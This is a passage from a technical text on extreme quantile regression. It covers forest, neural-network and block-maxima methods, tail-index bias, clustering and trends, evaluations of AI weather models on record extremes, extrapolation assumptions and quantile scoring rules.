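An ordinary regression forest chooses splits that separate cases with different means, which may have little to do with their tails. Gnecco and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 cases and 40 predictors. The outcome is a Student's t variable with 4 degrees of freedom, doubled if the first predictor is positive. The mean is zero everywhere, so a regression forest has no difference in means to split on, but the true 0.9995-quantile is 17.2 if the first predictor is positive and 8.6 otherwise.

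They therefore take the weights from a generalized random forest, a method that Susan Athey, Julie Tibshirani and Stefan Wager published in 2019. It allows other splitting rules, and for quantiles it chooses splits using differences at the levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 together. This detects the change of scale in the example. The forest could easily miss a predictor that alters only the far tail, because these three quantiles would stay almost unchanged.

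Suppose the forest in this example spreads its weight equally over 200 cases on the correct side. A quantile forest without extrapolation returns the largest of these 200 outcomes as its 0.9995-quantile. Where the scale is 1, this is typically about 5.1, compared with a true value of 8.6. The GPD can extrapolate beyond the local maximum, but it is fitted to only about 40 exceedances, and the standard error of ξ̂ is about 0.2. For case A in the table above, lowering or raising ξ by 0.2 with σ fixed moves the 0.9995-quantile from 65.6 to 38 or 133, respectively. The errors in σ̂ and ξ̂ partly offset each other, so the actual uncertainty is somewhat smaller.

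Gnecco and colleagues stabilise the estimates of the shape parameter ξ by adding a penalty λ(ξ − ξ₀)², where ξ₀ is the estimate from all exceedances together. A large λ makes the shape almost constant, while λ = 0 leaves the local estimates unpenalised. They also restrict ξ to values above −1. Below −1, the GPD density rises without bound at the upper limit, so placing that limit just above the largest exceedance can make the likelihood arbitrarily large. They choose λ and the minimum leaf size by cross-validation on the GPD deviance.

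In their simulations, the extremal forest was more accurate than quantile forests and earlier extreme value regressions, and about as accurate as boosting. They prefer the forest because it needs less tuning and because they could prove that its estimates of σ(x) and ξ(x) are consistent under certain conditions. Sebastian Engelke co-authored both the forest and the boosting method, so the comparison between them is not independent.

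Their main application is to the weekly wages of American men in the 1980 census. A later analysis of the same 65,023 men used a related method and estimated an index between 0.1 and 0.25. The index fell with years of education, while the typical level and the spread of high wages rose. Better-educated men thus had higher extreme wages at the levels studied, but a lighter tail. Taken literally, these estimates imply that less-educated men would have the higher wage quantiles at sufficiently extreme levels, although perhaps those levels are too rare to matter.

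### Neural networks and floods on the Aare

A neural network version has two outputs for each x, one for the scale and one for the shape, and is trained to minimise the average GPD deviance. The model that Pasche and Engelke published in 2024 also takes the estimated threshold as a predictor, because cases with a high threshold often have a large scale.

A practical difficulty is that the estimates of σ and ξ are correlated. At ξ = 0.25 the correlation is about −0.63, so a training step that raises one parameter tends to require a later step that lowers the other. Pasche and Engelke replace the scale with

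ν = σ(1 + ξ),

whose estimate is uncorrelated with that of ξ in large samples. This makes training more stable. They tune the network by its deviance on a separate validation set and stop training when that deviance no longer improves. A forecaster can also hold ξ constant and let only the scale vary. Richards and Huser discuss networks in which a few chosen predictors act through linear terms or smooth curves, so that one can still read off their effects, while the network handles the rest.

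Networks are most useful when the predictors have a structure that trees ignore, such as an order in time. Pasche and Engelke used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to forecast flood risk in the catchment of the Aare in Switzerland. The predictors were recent river flow and rainfall at several stations. For each day, the model gives a high quantile of the next day's flow and the probability that the flow will exceed a fixed level. The second output comes from the GPD directly:

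Pr(Y > y|x) ≈ p₀ · (1 + ξ(x)(y − u(x))/σ(x))^(−1/ξ(x)),

where u(x) is the threshold.

Traditional flood protection uses a static 100-year level, which the flow exceeds on average on one day in about 36,500. In the daily forecasts, this risk varies greatly between days. Suppose the static level is 600 cubic metres per second, ξ = 0.1 and p₀ = 0.2. On a dry day with u = 150 and σ = 20, the chance of exceeding 600 the next day is about 1 in 660,000. After heavy rain, with u = 300 and σ = 40, it is about 1 in 1,350. Even the higher probability is low, so a warning system would need to respond to changes in risk long before a flood becomes likely.

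Forecasts of this kind are hard to check. Thirty years of daily forecasts for one river cover about 11,000 days, but the expected number of days above the 100-year level is 0.3. One can test the model at the 0.99 or 0.999 level, but beyond that one has to rely on the GPD. The recurrent network is also trained on consecutive days, so 400 exceedances may come from far fewer separate floods.

### Regression on block maxima

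An older approach to extremes divides the data into blocks, such as years, and keeps only the largest observation in each. If a block contains m independent observations with the same distribution and m is large, the maximum approximately follows a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

Pr(maximum ≤ z) ≈ exp(−(1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)).

In the GEV, μ is the location, σ is the scale, and ξ is the same shape parameter as in the GPD. This method requires choosing a block size m instead of a threshold. The GEV is a poor approximation when blocks are small, but large blocks leave few maxima to fit.

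Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression*, adapted the extremal forest to block maxima. For each block, they keep the largest outcome and the predictors observed with it. They then estimate μ(x), σ(x) and ξ(x) by minimising the GEV deviance with weights from a generalized random forest.

They applied this to monthly maxima from a century of daily maximum temperatures at Fort Collins, Colorado. The estimated ξ ranged from −0.39 to −0.12, which implies a finite upper limit, so Weissman's formula would be wrong here. The location of the maxima rose almost linearly with the previous day's temperature.

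They use the same type of penalty on ξ as the extremal forest and choose λ by cross-validation. In one simulation, the deviance on the held-out cases was between 11.535 and 11.541 for every combination of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 and minimum leaf size from 5 to 50, which gives little reason to prefer one setting to another. The selected λ was 0.001 in all three simulation designs. Because the weights sum to one, the likelihood term is an average over cases, and by a rough calculation this λ moves ξ̂(x) less than 1 per cent of the way towards ξ₀.

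Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression*, use a penalty that Stuart Coles and Mark Dixon proposed in 1999. It multiplies the likelihood by

exp(−λ(1/(1 − ξ) − 1)^α) for ξ between 0 and 1,

by 1 for ξ at or below 0, and by 0 for ξ at or above 1. With λ = α = 1, the factor is 0.72 at ξ = 0.25 and 0.37 at ξ = 0.5. In Coles and Dixon's version the log-likelihood is a sum over all maxima, so the penalty matters less as the sample grows. In the forest version it is an average, so the penalty keeps its full strength unless λ shrinks with the sample size.

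### What the comparisons measured

If the m observations in a block are independent and have the same distribution, their maximum is at most z with probability F(z)^m. The τ-quantile of a single observation Y is therefore the τ^m-quantile of the maximum. With m = 40 and τ = 0.9995, this is the 0.98-quantile of the fitted GEV. Using the 0.9995-quantile of the GEV instead gives a value that single observations exceed 40 times more rarely than intended. At ξ = 0.25, that value is about 2.5 times too high.

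The formula in the 2025 paper omits this conversion. The 2026 paper includes it, but the reported errors suggest that the simulations did not apply it consistently. In the 2026 paper's first design, the outcome is again a Student's t variable with a scale of 1 or 2, now with 3 to 5 degrees of freedom. The design had 90,000 observations in blocks of 40, and every method, including the forests without extrapolation, was trained on the block maxima. The table shows the results for 40 predictors, converted to root mean squared errors. The last row gives the true quantiles for 4 degrees of freedom at the two scales.

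| Method | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEV forest with penalty | 5.7 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| GEV forest without penalty | 5.7 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| Additive GEV model | 5.7 | 9.7 | 16.2 |
| Quantile regression forest | 5.6 | 9.4 | 16.2 |
| Generalized random forest | 5.6 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| True quantile | 0.9 or 1.9 | 3.7 or 7.5 | 8.6 or 17.2 |

At the 0.8 level, every method has an error several times as large as the quantile itself, although this level is easy to estimate from 90,000 observations. The errors are probably this large because the methods estimated quantiles of the maximum, while the study compared those estimates with quantiles of a single observation. At 0.8, the two quantiles differ by 3.5 where the scale is 1 and by 7.0 where it is 2, about the size of the reported errors. The average errors are also strongly positive. For example, the penalized forest's estimates at the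 0.9 level were 6.3 too high on average.

When all the estimates are too high, the method with the lowest estimates has the smallest error. The penalty favours small values of ξ and so lowers the highest quantiles, which could explain why the penalized forest did best at the 0.9995 level. A further simulation supports this explanation, because the penalized forest also came first when the true ξ was 1.5, a value that its penalty rules out. At the 0.99 level, the 2025 study reports average errors of about 12 for all methods, in a design where the true quantile is typically 4 to 8. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence that GEV forests estimate extreme quantiles better than their competitors.

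Vidagbandji and colleagues also tested the methods on real data, measuring how far the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile was from its target, in binomial standard deviations. A correct quantile would average at most about 1. On the census wages, the penalized forest scored 4 at the 0.8 level, 60 at 0.995 and 467 at 0.9999. Every method was badly wrong, although the forest did better than its competitors at the three highest of the four levels tested.

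### The 2026 consistency theorem

The same team later provided the missing theory for the version without a penalty. Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues (2026), in *Existence and consistency of weighted maximum likelihood estimator for extreme quantile regression*, prove that a local maximum of the weighted likelihood exists and that ξ̂(x) converges to the true index at x. The errors in location and scale also vanish relative to the scale of the maxima. The main conditions are:

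- The true ξ(x) is above −1.
- The block size m grows faster than the logarithm of the number of blocks.
- The leaves of the forest shrink towards x, and no single case keeps a large share of the weight.
- The weights do not depend on the outcomes once the predictors are known, which a forest can achieve by using different cases for splitting and for estimation.
- The distribution of the maximum changes smoothly with x.

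The theorem's corollary covers quantiles of the maximum at a fixed level. With 2,000 blocks, for instance, about 20 maxima should exceed their 0.99-quantile, and more as the number of blocks grows. In the terms used here, such a quantile is intermediate, so the corollary does not guarantee accuracy beyond the data. The team also leaves for future work the proof of approximate normality that standard confidence intervals would require.

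A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes a block's maximum, given that it comes from a case with predictors x, is distributed like the largest of m observations that all have predictors x. This is reasonable if the predictors are constant within each block, such as an annual climate index used to model annual maxima, but it fails if they vary from case to case.

Suppose that half the cases in each block have scale 1 and half have scale 2, with ξ = 0.25. In large blocks, 16 out of 17 maxima come from the second group. A value from the first group is the block maximum only if it exceeds every value from the second group, so the few maxima from the first group are about as large on average as the rest. A regression of the maxima on the predictors of the cases that produced them would therefore find nearly the same quantile in both groups, even though the true quantiles differ by a factor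 of two.

The predictors vary within blocks in the paper's second simulation, which used 2,000 blocks of 13, and in its application to stock returns. In that simulation, Vidagbandji and colleagues report smaller errors than those of additive GEV models and quantile forests at levels from 0.99 to 0.9999. The first simulation drew outcomes directly from a GEV distribution, without blocks, and the errors shrank steadily as the sample grew from 100 to 4,000. This result supports the weighted likelihood, but the simulation does not test the step from blocks to single observations.

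The application uses a century of daily losses on ten American industry portfolios, filtered for changes in volatility. The model predicts the largest monthly loss in the energy portfolio from the other nine portfolios' losses on the same day, so it describes how sectors fall together rather than forecasting losses. At the 0.9999 level, the GEV forest's calibration score was 411, compared with 434 to 446 for its competitors. Each test set has 240 monthly maxima, so a score of 411 corresponds to about 64 values above a quantile that practically none should exceed.

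### What is lost by keeping only maxima

The block maxima method also discards useful data. Dividing 90,000 observations into blocks of 40 gives 2,250 maxima, but only about 1,430 of the 2,250 largest observations are the largest in their block. The method drops the other 820 and replaces them with smaller values from blocks that contain none of the top observations. A threshold method could keep the largest 2,250, or use more or fewer of them without redefining the blocks.

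In regression, losing predictor values is more serious than losing outcomes. A threshold model compares each outcome with the quantile expected for its own x, so a moderately large value counts as an exceedance in a group where large values are rare. Block maxima are chosen by comparing outcomes directly across cases with different predictors, so that group almost disappears from the data.

Maxima are still the natural choice when an archive contains nothing else, as with many old flood records. They also reduce clustering, since a three-day storm may produce three exceedances but usually only one annual maximum. When the individual observations are available, a forecaster can instead keep the largest exceedance from each storm, along with the predictors for that day. This deals with the clustering and still allows the threshold to vary with x.

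## When the assumed tail is wrong or the data change

An extrapolated quantile can be badly wrong even when the sample is large enough to make its sampling error small. The outcome may not follow a power law at the levels that supplied the tail observations, the process may change after the data end, or new cases may have predictor values unlike any in the sample. The standard errors given so far don't account for any of these problems, and more data of the same kind may not reduce the resulting errors.

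### A lognormal tail that looks like a power law

A lognormal outcome has a tail index ξ of zero because its logarithm is normal. But Hill's estimator gives about 0.42 when applied to the top 5 per cent of a very large standard lognormal sample. Extrapolating with that index from p = 0.05 to 0.0005 multiplies the starting quantile by 6.9, while the true ratio is 5.2. Extrapolating to p = 0.000005 multiplies it by 47, while the true ratio is 16.

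The gap widens because the power-law quantile grows by a factor of 2.6 each time the event becomes ten times rarer, while the lognormal's factor shrinks from 2.5 at the first step to 2.0, 1.8 and then 1.7. The two curves are hard to tell apart near the starting level, where the data are.

Raising the threshold improves the Hill estimate only slowly. It settles at 0.34 for the top 1 per cent, 0.28 for the top 0.1 per cent and 0.20 for the top millionth. A GPD does better from the same threshold because it has a free scale parameter. If it matches the lognormal's scale and local shape at the 0.95 level (ξ = 0.28), it puts the 0.9995-quantile at 29, compared with a true value of 27 and 35 from Weissman's formula. For the 0.999995-quantile, the GPD gives 116 and Weissman's formula gives 243, while the true value is 83.

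In a regression, this error can look like an effect of the predictors. If ln Y is normal with standard deviation s(x), the Hill estimate at x converges to about 0.42 · s(x) when it uses the top 5 per cent of values. A predictor that raises the standard deviation of ln Y from 1 to 1.5 then appears to raise the tail index from 0.42 to 0.63, although the true index is zero at every x.

### Choosing k when the power law is approximate

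Many heavy tails approach a power law with a correction that fades as p shrinks:

Q(1 − p) ≈ C · p^(−ξ) · (1 + D · p^r), with r above zero.

A small r means slow convergence. Hill's estimator ignores the correction, which shifts its average by about

−D · r/(1 + r) · (k/n)^r.

Statisticians call this shift second-order bias. It grows with k, while the variance, ξ²/k, falls. The k that minimises the mean squared error is proportional to n^(2r/(2r + 1)), so when the tail converges slowly (small r), the best k is small even in a large sample.

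For Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom, r is 0.5 and D is about −0.96. With 1,000 observations, the best k is about 25, and the bias and standard error of ξ̂ are each about 0.06. With 100,000 observations, the best k is about 250, and both errors are about 0.016. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the error by a factor of three to four, compared with the factor of ten expected for an exact power law.

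The lognormal is worse, because its departure from a power law shrinks more slowly than any power of p. The table shows Weissman estimates from 1,000 observations of its 0.9995-quantile, whose true value is 26.9.

| k | Starting level | Typical estimate | Bias | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.80 | 65.8 | +145% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 44.2 | +65% | 22% |
| 50 | 0.95 | 35.5 | +32% | 24% |
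| 10 | 0.99 | 28.3 | +5% | 31% |

Raising k from 10 to 200 reduces the sampling error by only a third, because a lower starting level also means a longer extrapolation. At k = 200, the estimate is typically more than four standard errors too high on the log scale, so a confidence interval that ignores bias would almost never contain the true value.

The usual diagnostic is a Hill plot, which shows ξ̂ for every k. It typically jumps around at small k and drifts at large k, and the forecaster looks for a flat stretch in between. But a flat stretch can mislead. In the lognormal example, the typical estimate rises from 0.42 at k = 50 to 0.47 at k = 100. That rise is about one standard error at k = 50, so many samples would show no visible trend.

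Jón Daníelsson and co-authors proposed in 2001 to choose k by bootstrap. Their method finds the best k in two sets of resamples, both smaller than the original sample, and uses the relation between these two values to calculate the best k for the full sample. Bias-reduced estimators instead keep a larger k and subtract an estimate of the second-order bias. Frederico Caeiro, Ivette Gomes and Dinis Pestana showed in 2005 that this correction need not increase the variance in large samples if the estimates of D and r use many more than k observations.

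In the Student's t example, where the true index is 0.25, Hill's estimator with k = 50 averages 0.35, and the correction with the true D and r lowers this to 0.28. Both approaches assume a correction of the form D · p^r, so neither has a sound basis for lognormal data. A forecaster can at least report the extreme quantile for several values of k. If the quantile changes across these values by more than its standard error, the interval from any single k is too narrow.

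### What changes when ξ reaches 1

Quantiles remain well defined when ξ reaches 1, but the mean becomes infinite, as does expected shortfall, a common risk measure that averages the losses beyond a given quantile. In a power-law tail, expected shortfall equals the quantile divided by 1 − ξ, so it is twice the quantile at ξ = 0.5 and ten times the quantile at ξ = 0.9. When ξ is close to 1, an error of 0.1 in ξ̂ therefore affects expected shortfall far more than the quantile.

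An infinite mean also affects how to judge estimators. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that an extreme quantile estimate has a finite mean in the limit when ξ is below 1. When ξ is 1 or more, the largest observation has an infinite mean, so one unusual simulated sample can dominate the average error of any method that uses that observation as its estimate, but the median error is still usable.

A 2020 dispute about Covid-19 forecasts also concerned means and quantiles. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued that epidemic forecasts had a poor record, and listed bad data, wrong assumptions and selective reporting among the causes. In *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*, Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied that single-number forecasts make no sense for an outcome with such a heavy tail, and that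 little can be inferred about the risk from their failure. They drew on Cirillo and Taleb's study of 72 historical epidemics, which had estimated a tail index above 1.

Suppose that death tolls in outbreaks that kill at least 1,000 people follow a power law with ξ = 1.5, cut off at a world population of eight billion. The median is then about 2,800 deaths and the 0.99-quantile one million. The cut-off makes the mean finite, at about 400,000, but 85 per cent of it comes from the deadliest 0.1 per cent of outbreaks. A sample of 72 outbreaks has a 93 per cent chance of containing none of these, so its average will usually be far below the true mean. Halving the cut-off lowers the mean by about a fifth but barely changes the median and the 0.99-quantile.

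Taleb and colleagues are therefore right that a forecast of the mean is nearly useless here. Their argument does not rule out forecasting a median or a high quantile, although the high quantile would be imprecise. Even if all 72 outbreaks followed an exact power law, a ξ̂ that was off by one standard error would make the estimated 0.99-quantile too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Some of the evidence for failure also concerned quantiles. In a separate study with other co-authors, Cripps and Tanner found that the next day's deaths in US states fell outside the initial 95 per cent intervals from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an influential modelling group in Seattle, as much as 70 per cent of the time. A heavy tail does not justify such poor coverage, because an interval can have correct coverage even when the mean is not finite. Ioannidis and colleagues recommend predictive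 distributions over point estimates, so the two sides disagree less about method than about what the failures imply for policy.

Ioannidis and colleagues also objected that the 72 epidemics in the data were the most famous ones, and that thousands of outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths may have gone unrecorded. Taleb and colleagues answered that extreme value theory uses only the largest events by design. This addresses missing outbreaks below the threshold, but missing outbreaks above it still bias the estimate if smaller ones are more likely to be missing. If the chance that an outbreak is recorded grows like the 0.2 power of its deaths, a true index of 1 will be estimated as about 1.25.

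### Clustered extremes

Most of the error formulas assume that extremes do not cluster in time. Chernozhukov and colleagues, for example, assume that one large market crash is unlikely to immediately follow another. The assumption often fails for raw financial returns, river flows and heatwaves.

The extremal index, θ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much exceedances cluster in the limit of high thresholds. The average cluster contains 1/θ exceedances, so if θ = 0.25, 50 exceedances come from about 12 separate events. If every cluster has exactly four exceedances, the standard error of a directly estimated quantile is twice what it would be if exceedances were independent. The standard error is larger still when cluster sizes vary, because one long episode can add many exceedances. With geometrically distributed sizes averaging four, the variance is seven times its value under independence,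 so the 50 exceedances carry about as much information as seven independent ones.

Clustering leaves the daily quantile unchanged but lowers the probability that a longer period contains any exceedance. If a river level has a daily exceedance probability of 1 in 36,500 and days are independent, about 1 per cent of years would contain an exceedance. With θ = 0.25, only about 0.25 per cent of years would, but each of those would have four such days on average. Converting quantiles of annual maxima into daily quantiles therefore requires replacing the number of days m by θm.

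Large losses cluster mainly because volatility stays high for weeks. Including recent volatility as a predictor can remove part of the clustering in exceedances, because the model then raises its quantile during those weeks. If exceedances still cluster, the forecaster can resample whole blocks of time to estimate the uncertainty.

### Trends and structural breaks

An extrapolated quantile reflects the mixture of conditions in the sample. Suppose the scale of a power-law outcome rose by half midway through the data, with ξ = 0.25 throughout. The outcome then exceeds any given extreme level 1.5⁴, or about five, times as often in the new regime as in the old one. A quantile fitted to all the data is based on the average of the two exceedance probabilities, so under the new regime the outcome exceeds it about 1.7 times as often as intended.

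A shift in the centre has a much larger effect on how often outcomes exceed an extreme quantile when tails are light. If a standard normal outcome shifts up by 1, it exceeds its old 0.999-quantile 18 times as often. For Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom, whose 0.999-quantile is 7.2, the same shift makes exceedances only 1.8 times as frequent.

A change in the tail index ξ can be hard to detect, and its effect grows the further one extrapolates. If ξ rises from 0.25 to 0.35, a hundredfold extrapolation should give a quantile 1.6 times as high as before, and a ten-thousandfold one 2.5 times as high. With 50 tail observations before the change and 50 after it, the difference between the two estimates of ξ has a standard error of about 0.06, so a test would often miss a change of 0.1.

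The forecaster can discard old data, but halving the sample also halves the number of exceedances. Alternatively, the forecaster can add time to the model as a predictor. This keeps all the data, but every forecast then extrapolates past the sample period and relies on the fitted trend continuing.

Counting records is a check that needs no tail model. In a stable climate, the 40th year of measurements has a 1 in 40 chance of being the hottest and the same chance of being the coldest. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compiled local records from 1979 to 2017 and looked for places that later broke them. The published version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), reports 162,751 heat records and 32,991 cold records in 2020. Many of the heat records belong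 to the same heatwaves, but a fivefold difference is what one would expect in a warming climate.

### AI weather models on record-breaking events

Zhang and colleagues collected these records to test whether AI weather models can forecast conditions more extreme than those in their training data. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any in 1979–2017 for the same place and calendar month. They compared three neural networks trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The networks were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi.

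Over all cases in 2020, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

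But the three networks each issue a single value and are trained to minimise an average error such as squared error, which pulls their forecasts towards the conditional mean. Selecting cases by their outcome then produces the same pattern even without a failure to extrapolate. Suppose temperature, measured in standard deviations from its mean, has a correlation of 0.9 with a physical forecast that varies as much as the temperature does. If both are normally distributed, multiplying the forecast by 0.9 gives the conditional mean. The original and scaled forecasts contain the same information but have different errors.

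| | Physical forecast | Conditional mean |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error, all days | 0.447 | 0.436 |
| Average forecast when the outcome is 3.5 | 3.15 | 2.84 |
| Root mean squared error when the outcome is 3.5 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Average forecast when the outcome is 4.5 | 4.05 | 3.65 |

The conditional mean has the smaller error overall but the larger error on extreme days, and its shortfall grows as the outcome rises. Zhang and colleagues recognised the danger of selecting on outcomes and ran a second test on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record. HRES also performed best on that test, but the test has the opposite selection problem because it leaves out records that a model failed to predict.

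In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include the original study's first author, re-examined the question. They used forecasts for 2022 and replaced Fuxi with Aurora, another neural network. The table gives their results for heat records over land, pooled over lead times of one to ten days.

| Model | Records missed | False alarms, as a share of predicted records | Predicted records per observed record |
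|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records but predicted 50% more than occurred. It therefore ranked first when only observed records counted. At longer lead times it ranked last on a measure that also counts false alarms, although that measure penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained similar amounts of information about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. An earlier study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), converted each model's forecasts into probabilities in the same way and found that the AI models usually had more potential to predict extremes.

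Forecasting a whole distribution avoids most of this ambiguity. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of heat in 2022 from two AI ensembles and the European Centre's 50-member physical ensemble. Depending on lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of the observed heat records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, a Google model with 64 members, the share was 9 to 17 per cent. Records occurred 48 per cent more often than the physical ensemble predicted, while WeatherNext 2's predicted frequency was within a few per cent of the observed frequency.

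A statistical correction of the physical ensemble assumed a normal distribution around a corrected mean, and records occurred 28 per cent less often than it predicted. Wessel and colleagues suggest that even a normal tail is too heavy for record temperatures.

These results depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the European Centre's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI ensembles clearly beat the physical one when judged against the operational analysis, on which they had been further trained, but not consistently when judged against ERA5. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were still hotter than every AI ensemble member, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physical ensemble.

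Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, looked further into the tail by raising the threshold above the old record in units of local variability. They scored forecasts on both the probability and the size of exceedances. Two days ahead, four AI ensembles beat the physical one by 18 to 34 per cent at the old heat record and by 55 to 62 per cent at two standard deviations above it. The AI ensembles also had a clear advantage for cold. For wind, the advantage varied between models, and most lost it at the highest thresholds and longest lead times.

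The 55 to 62 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 28 combinations of place and time passed the highest heat threshold, and some belong to the same heatwave. The physical ensemble predicted such events eight times as often as they occurred in ERA5, so the AI models improved on it mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 actual events, WeatherNext 2's error was 18 per cent larger than the physical ensemble's.

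*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) provides some further support. It tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational ones improved more on the physical ensemble near cyclones than globally.

The newer studies refute the general claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond local records, but they do not show that the models can extrapolate to conditions unlike any in their training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble weather that a globally trained model has already seen elsewhere. For example, London first reached 40°C in 2022, but the training data already included temperatures that high. Wessel and colleagues also do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they studied only one year of temperatures.

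### Assumptions that allow extrapolation in the predictors

Most quantile regressions have no worldwide archive to draw on. Engelke and colleagues explain that flexible models fail outside the range of the data because they assume almost nothing about the process, which makes their predictions there arbitrary. For instance, a forest predicts a constant, and a linear model continues in a straight line. Reliable extrapolation requires an assumption that connects the region without data to the region with data.

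Engression, a method by Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen, assumes that the noise enters before the regression function does:

Y = f(X + ε).

If f is increasing, the τ-quantile at x is f(x + e(τ)), where e(τ) is the τ-quantile of the noise. All the quantile curves then have the same shape and differ only by a horizontal shift. Suppose the data stop at x = 10 and the noise has a median of 0 and a 0.95-quantile of 2. The 0.95-quantile at x = 10 then equals the median at x = 12, where there are no data. Extreme outcomes near the edge of the data can therefore be used to estimate typical outcomes beyond it.

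Shen and Meinshausen prove that this works with a single predictor. If the noise is instead added after the function is applied, as in Y = f(X) + ε, the quantile curves differ by a vertical shift and the inference fails. One can check whether the horizontal gaps between fitted quantile curves are constant within the range of the data, but must assume that they stay constant outside it.

Niklas Pfister and Peter Bühlmann make a weaker assumption and get a range instead of a single curve. In the simplest version, they assume that the slope of the conditional mean beyond the data stays between the smallest and largest slopes seen within the data. If the mean is 20 at the edge of the data and the slope has varied between 1 and 3, then two units further out the mean lies between 22 and 26.

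Progression, by Gloria Buriticá and Sebastian Engelke, uses extreme value theory. It converts the predictor and the outcome to a common scale, the Laplace distribution, on which each tenfold reduction in exceedance probability adds the same amount. On that scale, the conditional median of the outcome often follows a nearly straight line when the predictor is large. Suppose the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.8. A predictor value exceeded once in 2,000 cases then has a Laplace value of 6.9, and the predicted median is 5.5, which the outcome exceeds about once in 500 cases.

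The final step converts this level into an outcome, which may again require an extreme quantile. Errors in the tail indices of both variables therefore affect the result. Buriticá and Engelke show that the relative error stays under control up to a limit that depends on the sample size, and they extend the method to several predictors with additive effects.

Leroux and colleagues developed a method for many heavy-tailed predictors. It assumes that once the predictors are large, only their direction (their sizes relative to one another) matters. If the outcome grows with the predictors, the method first divides it by ‖x‖, the size of the largest predictor. It then keeps the k cases with the largest ‖x‖ and fits a support-vector machine, a flexible regression with a penalty on complexity, to their directions by minimising the pinball loss. To forecast a new case, it multiplies the fitted quantile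 by that case's ‖x‖, so doubling all the predictors doubles the forecast.

They tested it on daily river flow at 31 stations in the upper Danube basin, predicting the median flow at one station from the other 30. They used GPD tails to put all the stations on a common scale. They evaluated predictions on the 1 per cent of test days with the largest flows, and the best fits came from the top 5 to 10 per cent of training days. A version that used the raw flows instead of their directions predicted poorly on those test days.

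The study tests only the median, not high quantiles. It also treats the days as independent and shuffles them before splitting the data, so days from the same flood can end up in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole floods would be closer to a real forecast. The assumption is also doubtful for this river. When the largest flows were far from the target station, the ratio of the station's flow to the maximum fell towards zero, which the example behind the method does not allow. Leroux and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may not strictly hold, and chose a target station whose floods tend to coincide with those of its neighbours. At a station without such neighbours, the ratio could approach zero in most floods, leaving little for the method to predict.

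## Scoring and backtesting extreme quantile forecasts

A forecaster has to compare forecasts with later outcomes to tell whether a model has the wrong tail or the data have changed. At extreme levels this comparison provides little evidence, because very few outcomes should exceed even a good forecast.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Over many cases, 10 per cent of outcomes should lie above the 0.9-quantile. To check a whole predictive distribution F, one computes F(y), the quantile level of each outcome y. For a calibrated forecast, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecast is sharp if its predictive distributions are narrow, which depends only on the forecasts and not on the outcomes. Statisticians usually aim for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated, because issuing the same long-run distribution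 every day can be perfectly calibrated but give little information.

The values of F(y) can be uniform even when every forecast is wrong. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) repeats a known example in which the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to shift a copy of the true distribution up or down, then issues an equal mixture of the true distribution and the shifted copy. The errors cancel across forecasts, which makes the values of F(y) exactly uniform. A stricter condition, auto-calibration, requires that whenever the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow it.

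### From the pinball loss to the CRPS

A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Proper scores measure calibration and sharpness together. The pinball loss is a proper score for one quantile, and averaging it over several levels gives a proper score for the quantiles at those levels.

Epidemiologists often use an equivalent version based on intervals. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe it for the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected 23 quantiles per forecast. If a central interval from l to u should contain a share 1 − α of outcomes, its interval score is

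(u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

The weighted interval score multiplies each interval score by α/2, adds half the absolute error of the median, and divides the total by the number of intervals plus one half. The result is twice the average pinball loss.

| Level | Forecast | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 |
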